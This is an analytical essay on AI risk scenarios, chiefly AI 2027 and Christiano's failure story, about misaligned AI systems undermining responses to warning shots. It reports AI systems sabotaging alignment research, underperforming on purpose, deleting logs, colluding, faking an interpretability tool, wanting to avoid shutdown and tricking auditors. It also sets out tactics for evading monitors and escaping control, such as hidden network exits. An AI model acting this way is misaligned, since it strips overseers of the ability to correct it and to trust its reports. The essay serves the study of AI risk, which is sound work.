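# AI scenarios in which a misaligned system shapes the response to its own warning shots

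## What would it mean for an AI to shape the response to its own warning shot?

In several published stories about advanced AI, an early incident should have led people to stop or repair a dangerous system, but AI systems help weaken the response. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the US president orders a system called Agent-4 and a rival system to test each other for hidden aims. Agent-4 deletes the most damaging evidence from its logs before the tests begin and casts suspicion on its rival, so the scientists get an ambiguous result. In China, where engineers are running a stolen copy of Agent-4, an allied AI helps local experts read the published findings and nudges them towards doubt.

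That story is a variation on *AI 2027*, the best-known work of this kind, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. Companies and governments have mishandled many warnings without an AI misleading them, so any story in which an AI spoils the response needs an explanation of what the AI contributed to the failure.

### Terms, and a dispute about one of them

A warning shot is an incident that reveals a dangerous fault in AI systems while people can still respond to it. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, whether or not it hides them. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, and point out that misalignment need not lead to loss of control, since good enough safety measures might contain a misaligned system. The *International AI Safety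 Report 2026* (2026) lists concealing undesirable actions among the behaviours that misalignment could lead to.

A scenario is a detailed story of how events could unfold. People write scenarios or play them out to examine causes as well as to predict. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) surveyed such material and counted a passage as a concrete scenario only if it gave causal details of how the outcome arose, in either a narrative or a closely argued abstract case, so "the AI takes over" would not count.

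In a tabletop game, people play governments, companies or AI systems and decide their moves in turn. In Day After AGI, a series run by the research organisation RAND, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a sudden crisis involving advanced AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) report in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that two games at their think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, exposed a gap in how people understand the consequences of losing control of an AI. About 25 tabletop games informed the written scenario *AI 2027*.

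People disagree about what counts as a warning shot. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact". Branwen's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Some observers saw an early sign of manipulative machines, while others saw a bug that Microsoft could patch, and people were soon making jokes and songs about it. According to Branwen, such reactions are to be expected because a warning shot by definition does no serious harm, and a harmless failure looks clumsy or even endearing. A promise to take a risk seriously once a warning shot arrives is circular, because people call an event a warning shot only if it convinces them that the risk is serious.

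The definition above avoids part of this circularity. It does not require that anyone be persuaded, and it allows for harm, whereas Branwen would call a fatal incident simply a disaster. But it still depends on the word "reveals", and an incident reveals nothing until somebody interprets it correctly. An AI that spoils the inquiry could therefore keep an incident from counting as a warning shot. A terrible event also does not guarantee a good response. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, rejects the hope that smaller disasters will win people over to AI safety without further work.

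One remedy is to set the criteria for judging incidents before any occur. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research, level 2 includes isolated incidents in deployed systems, and level 4 adds widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. Such a scale leaves less room for argument after an incident, but it depends on honest records, and a system that concealed its behaviour well would be rated lower than it should be.

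### Six stages of response

People respond to an incident in six stages: they notice it, investigate it, interpret it, decide what to do, repair the fault and remember the lesson. An incident in the AI Futures Project story is a good baseline because no AI visibly interferes with the response. A hospital network asks a model called Neuro-2 to update the software in its medication dispensers. Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the code run faster, and four intensive-care patients die of extra doses.

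The problem goes unnoticed until someone connects the deaths with an update from weeks before. Companies increasingly use AI systems for this kind of monitoring, and a monitor could suppress the alert or fail to raise one. Researchers at NeuroMorph, the company that built Neuro-2, then investigate by reading the model's logs and written reasoning, and discover that it had recognised the danger of overdose and told nobody. They can discover this only because the model left a legible record. If it had edited the log, or if the company had asked another copy of Neuro-2 to read the records, the inquiry might have found only a "coding error".

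Even when people agree on what happened, they can disagree about what it means. The removed check could be one careless shortcut or a sign that the model habitually hides risks from engineers. In the story, the safety team looks further and finds evidence for the second reading, which is that the model's cheating on its training tasks had seemed to decline largely because it had become harder to catch. An AI adviser trying to steer people toward the first reading could do so without lying, by stressing how rare the failure was and not suggesting a wider search.

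The decision in this case is fairly strong. NeuroMorph withdraws the model, and Congress requires the leading companies to submit their systems to the Department of Energy for testing. An AI that executives or officials listened to could have tried to sway them at this point, for instance by emphasizing the downsides of a delay.

The repair goes less well. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that it devotes to safety from 4% to 9% and retrains the model. The successor behaves better, but staff cannot tell whether the training removed the fault or taught the model to hide it. An AI that helped write the training programme or the tests could exploit that uncertainty.

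The company then deploys the successor internally because a competitor is pulling ahead. Race pressure, the fear that slowing down will hand the lead to a rival company or country, weakens the lesson of the four deaths within about two months, without any help from an AI. An AI could make people forget faster by leaving an incident out of the summaries and training material that later staff rely on. It could also spread a false account of what happened, as Agent-4 does later in the same story when it tells foreign leaders that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance.

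### The mechanisms

In these stories, AI systems shape the response mostly through eight mechanisms, several of which act at more than one stage.

- An AI alters or withholds evidence, so that investigators work from a false or incomplete record.
- An AI does the investigation, because people cannot read the records fast enough themselves; after the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators had to rely on one of the models involved.
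- An AI advises the people who decide, and its choice of options and emphasis tilts the decision.
- AI systems collude, which means that they help one another against the wishes of the people they work for.
- An AI supplies a superficial fix that removes the visible symptom and leaves the fault in place.
- An AI campaigns in public, openly or through others, to change what voters and foreign governments believe about the incident.
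- People come to depend on an AI so heavily that switching it off looks worse than the danger.
- Repeated alarms, false or merely minor, dull people to the one that matters.

The last two can happen without any plotting by the AI. For example, a hospital that has rebuilt its whole pharmacy around one model will hesitate to shut it down, whether or not the model is honest.

### Deliberate and unintended influence

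Influence is deliberate when an AI steers the response to serve its own aims. It is unintended when AI systems distort the response without planning to, because of how developers trained them or how people use them. For example, an executive who hopes that the hospital deaths were a freak accident might ask for an assessment from a chatbot trained to please its users, and get a reassuring one. A scheming system might have written the same assessment. *AI 2027* describes both kinds of influence, with a model that mostly tries to look good to its overseers and a successor that knowingly works against them.

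Getting a second opinion, or asking the same question from the opposite side, will often expose a system that is only flattering the user, because its answer changes with the person asking. But a system that is pursuing a particular outcome can prepare for the second question. An experiment in which models flatter their users is therefore weak evidence about whether they would scheme.

Uuk and colleagues adopt a related distinction from an earlier safety report, between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems out of trust or under competitive pressure, until effective oversight becomes impractical. In active loss of control, the systems work around or against oversight. Passive loss of control overlaps with unintended influence and depends on deference, which means accepting an AI's judgement when one cannot check it or does not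 bother to.

Motive is usually the hardest thing to establish in real incidents. *Deviant Machines*, by the criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), studies cases from May to September 2026 in which AI agents under training or evaluation reached external systems, published malicious software packages and invented identities to manipulate programmers. It calls this conduct deviant rather than criminal because the agents broke rules without the intent that criminal law assumes. It also separates the evidence about who acted from the evidence about why. The same caution applies when an AI distorts an inquiry, because a missing log entry may prove tampering without showing its purpose.

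### What a scenario can and cannot show

A good scenario shows that a causal path is coherent. Each event gives a sufficient reason for the next, the actors know only what they could know, and nobody has to behave absurdly. Vague fears often turn out to be incoherent when someone tries to write them down step by step. Comparing several scenarios can also show that a remedy for one would make another worse. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of tight restrictions on who may use powerful AI, which guard against some dangers but make it easier for a few people to concentrate power.

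A scenario cannot show how likely its path is, and a vivid one tends to mislead readers about this. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the effect in 1983 with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second probability cannot exceed the first, because the suspension happens whenever both events happen. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the pair. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving it a cause.

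Adding a motive has the same effect. In another of their problems, students judged whether a man under police investigation had killed an employee. They ranked the killing as more probable when the description added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Stories about scheming AIs are full of such motives, so readers are likely to find these stories more convincing than they should.

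Calculating the probability of a whole story partly corrects the tendency to overestimate it when each step seems likely. If a story needs six independent things to go wrong in turn, each with a probability of 80%, the probability that all six happen is 0.8^6, or about 26%.

That figure depends on the steps being independent, which they rarely are in these stories. If one AI keeps the logs, runs the inquiry and briefs the minister, succeeding at the first task makes it more likely to succeed at the next. Dependence can also lower the AI's chances, because people who catch it editing its logs will check everything else it touches. The AI may also have more than one way to reach the same outcome. The numbers below are invented and show only how much the answer changes.

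| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent steps at 80% | 0.8⁶ | 26% |
| First step 80%; each later step 95% once the earlier ones have happened | 0.8 × 0.95⁵ | 62% |
| First two steps 80%; the other four 50%, because people have grown wary | 0.8² × 0.5⁴ | 4% |
| Two independent routes, each of six steps at 80% | 1 − (1 − 0.8⁶)² | 46% |

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls careless use of the first row the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky argues that people forget to update on the earlier stages, overlook other routes to the outcome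 and avoid assigning high probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds for cryonics Yudkowsky had also criticized, replied that he had accounted for the earlier stages, and asked for more evidence that the method misleads before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, since breaking an event into stages is sound as long as each probability assumes that the earlier stages have already happened.

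The essay *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes conjunctive disasters, which need several conditions to hold together, from disjunctive ones, which need only one of several. Any single story of a failed response is conjunctive, but failure in general is closer to disjunctive, because a sound response needs all six stages to go tolerably well. If each stage independently went well 80% of the time, the whole response would succeed only 26% of the time. One can therefore doubt every particular scenario and still expect the response to fail. This calculation is too simple, though, since a strong repair may make up for a muddled investigation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly presents its own chain of failing safeguards as one possible progression, which an effective barrier could interrupt and some dangers would bypass.

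In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual decline contain feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that makes them better. Societies in these stories slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real ones argue, organise and sometimes reverse course. Jedlička is writing about gradual decline, but the objection also applies to any scenario in which a public scandal leads to no change.

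Nobody can estimate a scenario's probability from the story alone, but researchers can test its parts. Uuk and colleagues did this for loss of control in general. They graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that a dangerous system would need, including strategic deception and persuasion. They asked whether each study measured what it set out to measure and whether its results would carry over to real use. Deception and persuasion were both rated "weakly plausible", the highest rating any property received. The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the properties are. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and none of the 19 studies scored high for realism.

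## How does the AI in AI 2027 survive being caught?

The warning shot in *AI 2027* is a set of odd test results, with no deaths or damage. In September 2027, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American AI industry, find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control. In one ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, and by the middle of 2030 a descendant of the model has killed almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down, exposes Agent-4 and switches it off. The endings diverge at a single committee vote, so comparing them helps separate the AI's influence from what people do on their own.

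### The case against Agent-4

By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each a better AI researcher than any human and about 50 times as fast. They reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that a model feeds back into itself in place of words. Researchers could follow an older model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers or acts, but they cannot read neuralese. Agent-3, the older model meant to supervise Agent-4, cannot make sense of Agent-4's version either. This is an assumption, and *AI 2027* says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

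Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. The training also rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, it rewarded claims that merely looked honest as well. As a result, Agent-4 wants to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It doesn't try to escape. As long as OpenBrain trusts it, it will get to design the next model, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the Spec, OpenBrain's document on how its models should behave. In the meantime, it deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research (research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) that might expose it.

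Agent-3 finds the first clue by adding random noise to copies of Agent-4. Noise ought to make a model worse at everything, but these copies get better at some alignment tasks. That would make sense if Agent-4 had been subtly sabotaging its work and the noise disrupted the sabotage. Researchers also use probes, tools trained to recognise certain kinds of thought from the activity inside a network. The probes keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 has to think about those subjects when it does alignment research, but the probes sometimes flag them during unrelated work.

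Further evidence comes from models that the safety team has made misaligned on purpose. These show that if a model were scheming, OpenBrain's training would not reliably remove the scheming and its tests would not reliably reveal it.

The evidence against Agent-4 could have an innocent explanation. Probes give false alarms, models often respond to small changes in ways nobody can explain, and the experiments with deliberately misaligned models show only that Agent-4 could be hiding something. Agent-3 has also set traps for Agent-4, but they were shorter and simpler than its daily work, so Agent-4 recognised them and behaved well. This left the researchers with grounds for suspicion but no proof, so Agent-4 has already affected the response before anyone meets to discuss it.

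AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would catch scheming of this kind, since Agent-4 is somewhat superhuman at the relevant skills and a real company might put less effort or expertise into looking than the one in the scenario.

### The vote and the quick fixes

The worried researchers circulate a memo inside the company. They want to suspend Agent-4 until they understand what is going on, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind.

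By now, Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's day-to-day work, including its cybersecurity. Some copies watch the network for suspicious traffic, others attack it to find weaknesses, and others fix those weaknesses. Agent-3 reviews every line of code, but Agent-4 is much smarter. The computing budget also limits supervision. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring, with a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, can check about a tenth of what Agent-4 computes.

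In October a whistleblower gives the memo to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, which also worries about job losses and OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives to manage the company jointly. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

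The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it could end in an AI takeover if it is misaligned. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive. They think even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data centre with Agent-3 monitoring it. They add that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring that lets work continue at almost full speed.

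In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Humans make every argument in these scenes. Agent-4 could interfere, since it guards the network on which the memo circulates, but it does not delete a file, brief a member or plant a rumour. Agent-3 may have had a weaker influence. OpenBrain has been asking it for advice on strategy and on handling the government since June, and it tends to tell people what they want to hear. When staff ask for its opinion of the AI race, it mentions serious theoretical concerns and adds that current methods seem to be working well so far. But the story doesn't link this habit to the vote, which race pressure and weak evidence seem enough to explain.

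The promised safety measures are a change to the Spec and some retraining with a new technique. The warning signs go away and the leadership is easily persuaded that it has dealt with the risk, but the fault remains. Experiments would have to show whether retraining would work this way on a real model. In the story, it leaves the worried researchers much worse off than the vote alone did, because they can now only remember the strange results they could show other people in October, and the official account is that the company has fixed whatever caused them. Agent-4 carries on as before but takes more care to avoid proving the researchers right.

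### Agent-5 and the committee's evidence

From this point Agent-4 influences the response deliberately. Its official task is to develop Agent-5. Making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 takes very similar research to making it loyal to the Spec, so Agent-4 can do most of the work openly. Weaker models read most of Agent-4's output, understand some of it and flag some of the lies. When people ask for an explanation, Agent-4 pretends that the research is beyond human understanding and then explains it in a needlessly confusing way. The excuse is hard to reject because some of the research really is beyond them.

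OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers working on this, and many copies of Agent-3 to help them. The copies can write experiments quickly, but nobody can trust them to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. The team writes more urgent memos, though the company was already ignoring the previous ones.

In November, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally, running 400,000 copies that share a memory. Agent-4 has built it around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 are all supposed to monitor Agent-5. But Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and managers find it hard to justify spending more on a less capable system, so Agent-2 does most of the monitoring and is hopelessly outclassed. Agent-4 colludes with Agent-5, which also designed much of the monitoring system.

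The committee now gets its information through Agent-5, the system it is supposed to be judging. Agent-5 has read the company's emails and internal messages, so it has a very good idea of what evidence would make the committee stop the project and what evidence would make it grant more freedom. It ensures that the first kind never appears and quickly produces the second kind in polished form.

Part of that evidence is a fake interpretability tool, a program that supposedly shows what a model is thinking. It gives accurate results in every test case but falsely shows that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The trick works because researchers can validate such a tool only on cases where they already know the answer, and they do not know the answer for Agent-5. Anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist, because they have to argue that a tool with a perfect test record is wrong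 about Agent-5.

AI 2027 adds that persuading the committee is fairly easy. Its members have already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind. On that account, Agent-5 mostly keeps people from correcting a mistake they made without its influence.

Agent-5 may also influence the US decision to reject a pause with China. Chinese safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary with their own case that AI is misaligned, and DeepCent has fallen to three months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. In October, the main argument against pausing was that China would take the lead. That argument is much weaker now that China wants to pause too. But Agent-5 has shown the committee how it could help the military attack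 China through untraceable hacking and win the race outright. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and the President agrees with them. AI 2027 doesn't specify how much Agent-5's promises affected this refusal, but they made victory look attainable, and I doubt the President would have refused as easily without them.

By December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. Within a few months, most senior officials trust it as an adviser, and losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. It gives them useful hints about what a particular senator wants and suggests a trade. It also plays down the arguments for anything that would go against its interests. A few people notice the slant, but it is hard to prove, and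 others ignore or discredit them. AI 2027 discusses superhuman persuasion in an appendix.

Earlier false alarms also help Agent-5. People remember warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, massive disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true, and they put the new warnings in the same category. Agent-5 did not need to arrange this. It also benefits from keeping its own record clean, and it breaks rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

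Trust in Agent-5 grows as weeks pass without an incident, but how much it should grow depends on how a scheming AI would behave. Suppose someone initially thinks Agent-5 is equally likely to be honest or scheming, and that an honest AI never causes a visible incident. If a scheming AI had an 80% chance of getting through each week without an incident, 26 quiet weeks would reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.3%. If a more patient one had a 99% chance, the same 26 weeks would reduce it only to about 44%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a clean record is weak evidence of honesty when a scheming AI would have good reason to wait.

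The critics' last remaining objection is to the safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. They point out that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases and that some of the assumptions look subtly flawed. Their opponents reply that nobody expected a proof and that nothing bad has happened. "AI 2027" puts the last plausible chance of human control at December 2027, well before most people in the story see any reason to worry.

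### The opposite vote

In the slowdown ending, two committee members switch sides and the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain does not shut Agent-4 down at once, because those who want to race ahead are still strong, but it locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies had used to exchange thoughts. The half a million copies now have to message one another in English on Slack, a workplace chat program, where weaker models can read everything they write.

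This is a problem for Agent-4, because it has already told many lies and its copies must keep inventing new ones to support them. The alignment team uses the weaker models to find these lies and trains a lie detector on them. AI companies had earlier lie detectors, but these raised so many false alarms that the companies ignored them.

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five and makes groupthink less likely. The researchers isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. The copies cannot communicate, but they all choose the simplest strategy, claiming that the work is too complicated for humans. The researchers know the field and keep asking about details, where the copies have no agreed story and contradict one another. Using the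 lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 has largely solved the problem of understanding how networks like itself think. Agent-4 hid the solution in order to use it to control Agent-5. OpenBrain's leaders finally have enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

In both endings, Agent-4 has the same aims, the researchers present the same evidence, and DeepCent is equally close. In the slowdown ending, the committee acts because of public pressure and its own fears, but the public is just as angry in the race ending. AI 2027 therefore does not really explain why the vote changes. It treats the vote as a close decision that could go either way, and follows the consequences of each outcome.

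A vote to slow down would not have been enough. If the committee had paused the work and then asked Agent-4 to explain its actions with its shared memory intact, the copies could have agreed on one consistent false story. Isolation turns their number into a weakness. Suppose two isolated copies invent the same false detail 80% of the time because they think alike. They will agree on all of 20 independent questions only about 1% of the time (0.8^20). These figures are also made up, and honest copies would sometimes disagree too, but long questioning clearly favours the investigators as long as the copies cannot confer.

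The outside researchers matter because the copies don't need to coordinate to give their first excuse, that the research is too hard to explain. A less expert team might have accepted this, as OpenBrain does in the race ending. The researchers in the slowdown ending also treat each new lie as data, whereas the leaders in the race ending want the warning signs to stop, which a little retraining achieves.

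OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. It is still misaligned, because its training is largely the same as before, but people can follow its thoughts and would notice any substantial plotting. Reasoning readably also makes it less capable. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, while Agent-4 could speed it up by a factor of 70. OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent, and makes up for it when the President gives the company the computing power of five American rivals.

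Even in the slowdown ending, people end up trusting AIs' claims about safety. OpenBrain needs Agent-4's help to train Safer-1 and believes it can control Agent-4 during the training. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligent model, Safer-4. AIs have written most of its safety case and most of the tests, and the alignment team knows it would discover any problem too late. Some researchers beg for more time. The company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind, much as the committee did in the race ending. The company survives because Safer-4 really is aligned.

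Even in the hopeful ending, a warning fails in China. DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same fault as Agent-4, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick alignment method that seems good to everyone in the room. Nobody locks the model's memory or calls in outsiders. When American diplomats later warn that the next model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, the Chinese have older models build and run a series of tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests ran, but the discussion produces no result. DeepCent-2 is in fact misaligned, and it later betrays the Chinese government in a secret bargain with Safer-4.

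### Would Agent-4 have done nothing?

One reader objected that Agent-4 is implausibly passive in letting people lock the shared memory. It knows the techniques they use to detect misalignment, and its security work lets it read the network traffic in which they discuss their suspicions, so it should have realised that they had caught it.

One of the scenario's authors had considered this objection before publication and offered several answers. Agent-4 might excel at AI research but not be good enough at corporate politics to get the outcome it wants. The committee might have decided out of Agent-4's sight and locked the memory before Agent-4 could react. Trying to escape or hack the data centres during the discussions would have been extremely risky. And if Agent-4 was able to win by persuasion, the result would be roughly what the race ending depicts, so the objection is best understood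 as a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely.

The reader was not satisfied, because doing nothing is also risky if there is a real chance that the committee will vote to slow down. Agent-4 could have planted a hidden way out of the network that would work even after a shutdown. It could have let a competitor steal a copy of it and blamed the theft on the difficulty of defence. Or it could have interfered in the politics by leaking embarrassing facts about the committee's more cautious members or giving better advice to the faction that wanted to continue. Locking the memory would also take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from Agent-4, which runs cybersecurity.

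The author conceded that these strategies were plausible, though perhaps not low-risk, and called the objection the best the team had received. None of the strategies had come up in the team's tabletop games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

The reply about uneven abilities works better for persuasion than for tampering. Agent-4 may well be bad at politics, but computer security is one of its strengths. A footnote to the race ending in *AI 2027* gives it a better than even chance of finding flaws in the servers it runs on, after which it might directly control what the human teams see. An AI with that ability could have changed the results of the noise experiment or the probes before the memo was written. It might have held back because the changes could be discovered, but then the slowdown ending depends on Agent-4 being cautious as well as on people being careful.

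The objection weakens the race ending much less, because there Agent-4 gets the result it wants without acting. But if a real Agent-4 would have interfered before the vote, the scenario understates the AI's part in the failure, and the 6–4 split is a poor guide to how close such a decision would be.

### What the authors have revised

Most of the later revisions concern dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At the 65% rate, the scenario's rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines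 Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the team's timelines had shortened slightly again by August.

The change in November was much larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used these estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large below 4%. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Agent-4 reaches that level in the same year in the story.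 They also write that companies are not on track to align such a system.

The team said from the start that the slowdown ending was not a recommendation, although it thought the vote to slow down was the better choice. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out what the team would prefer. It describes the outcome of the earlier scenario as either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The concentration of power fits the slowdown ending, in which a small group controls the AIs. In the new scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and companies publish their AI research. Outsiders could then learn about a system like Agent-4 without a leaked memo and examine the evidence without being invited onto a committee.

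Kokotajlo still regards concealment as the main reason learning from incidents will not be enough. In an interview recorded in late July (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Rodriguez asked him why OpenAI could not simply learn from the Hugging Face break-in and keep correcting faults as they appeared. He answered that an AI that understands its own situation may realise that it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to. Developers would then have no reliable signal to act on. He thought it more likely than not that, under current conditions, AIs would turn on people.

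## Can warnings be lost when no AI sets out to hide them?

Kokotajlo's argument depends on an AI that knows it is misaligned and hides it. Other writers have described societies that stop getting useful warnings, or can no longer act on them, without any AI having a secret plan from the start. Exposing one scheming system would not solve these societies' problem, which comes from how they train AI systems and use them to compete.

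### Systems trained never to cause a complaint

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) opens with an economic boom. AI systems run factories and warehouses, design robots, choose investments and help the US military decide which drones to buy. Before long, nobody can judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so people look at results instead, checking whether money arrives in their accounts, whether customers like the products, and whether American cities survive in war games.

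Some of the systems get good results by cheating. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out only when trying to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and its quarterly report looks excellent even though there is no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the communications coming out of it and make everything look fine.

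These are warning shots, and people respond to them sensibly. Regulators shut down the fund. Developers add a heavy penalty for any fraud discovered later, and they replace inflated audit figures with the corrected ones. The military checks on the city by satellite. Over time people add more cameras, audit the auditors, and keep recordings that would show if anyone threatened an auditor, and the crude frauds stop.

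But a system is penalized only if somebody eventually reports a problem, so the training rewards it for making sure that nobody does. It can do this by causing no harm or by causing harm that nobody will detect. As long as people understand the factories and the sensors, undetectable harm is difficult and the new penalties work well. The difference between causing no harm and causing undetectable harm starts to matter once machines design and build the sensors, the communications network and most of the factories.

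Even a frightening episode seems to end well. Drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to their owners, so every city needs automated defences. New rules then make attacks traceable, and people are safe again. They know the rules work because the attacks have stopped, but they do not understand how the rules or the surveillance behind them operate.

For a time, watchdog systems can explain why some development is dangerous, and people act on what they learn. Later the explanations become too hard to follow. When people look into a suspected problem, some of their AI auditors always find that nothing is wrong. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always find a problem but cannot demonstrate it in a way a person would understand. Inspecting the site does not settle the matter, because investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components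 they cannot identify. They can follow a part along the supply chain without learning what it is for, and have to ask another AI whether the factory makes widgets or weapons.

Suppose an auditor raises the alarm in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. Its alarm multiplies the odds of danger by nine, so someone who had put the risk at 5% should now put it at about 32%. An auditor that always raises the alarm, or always gives the all-clear, is useless because its report is the same whether or not there is danger, and the estimate should stay at 5%. In Christiano's story people have grown numb to warnings, but even someone who kept listening would be no better informed. In ordinary alarm fatigue, the alarms still carry information, but people ignore them.

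In one scenario, the systems that detect problems eventually fail, and no report shows it. Machines plant security flaws in sensors, destroy cameras too fast for anyone to notice, and seize the data centres that store their training data. They stop or kill people who try to intervene. Few experts are surprised by then, and they cannot identify a moment when knowing one more fact would have saved them.

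AI systems do hide things at the beginning and end of this story. In a discussion with readers, Christiano said that every machine in it is misaligned. Each searches for plans whose results people will approve of in hindsight, and some carry out plans that they can easily tell their users would reject. The systems' influence is unintended in the long middle part, when alarms lose their meaning because of how people trained the auditors and how complicated the world has become. That loss makes the final tampering possible.

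One reader asked why a security AI would not earn a large reward by exposing the tampering in advance. Christiano answered that people would train systems to explain such risks if they could understand the explanations. For the story to work, the dangerous plans must not look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. They might depend on interactions between computer systems that no human can follow. He considered this one of the main ways the story is more pessimistic than his real expectations, since he thought people would probably have more time to solve the problem with AI help.

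Christiano estimated that the story was at about the "10-20th percentile" on each of several scales. In the story, alignment is harder than he expected, society is more competent, the outcome is worse, and getting a system to adopt its training objective at all is a surprisingly small problem. The percentiles rate how unusual each assumption is, not how likely the whole story is. He also doubted that society would be so competent and unified. In a messier version, AI systems would be stealing and committing fraud everywhere much earlier. People would have plenty of warnings but no working way to respond, because the institutions that should correct the systems would be collapsing.

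### The production web

Christiano's story would end differently if each machine were honest. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) emphasizes the competition between the machines' owners. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors coexist.

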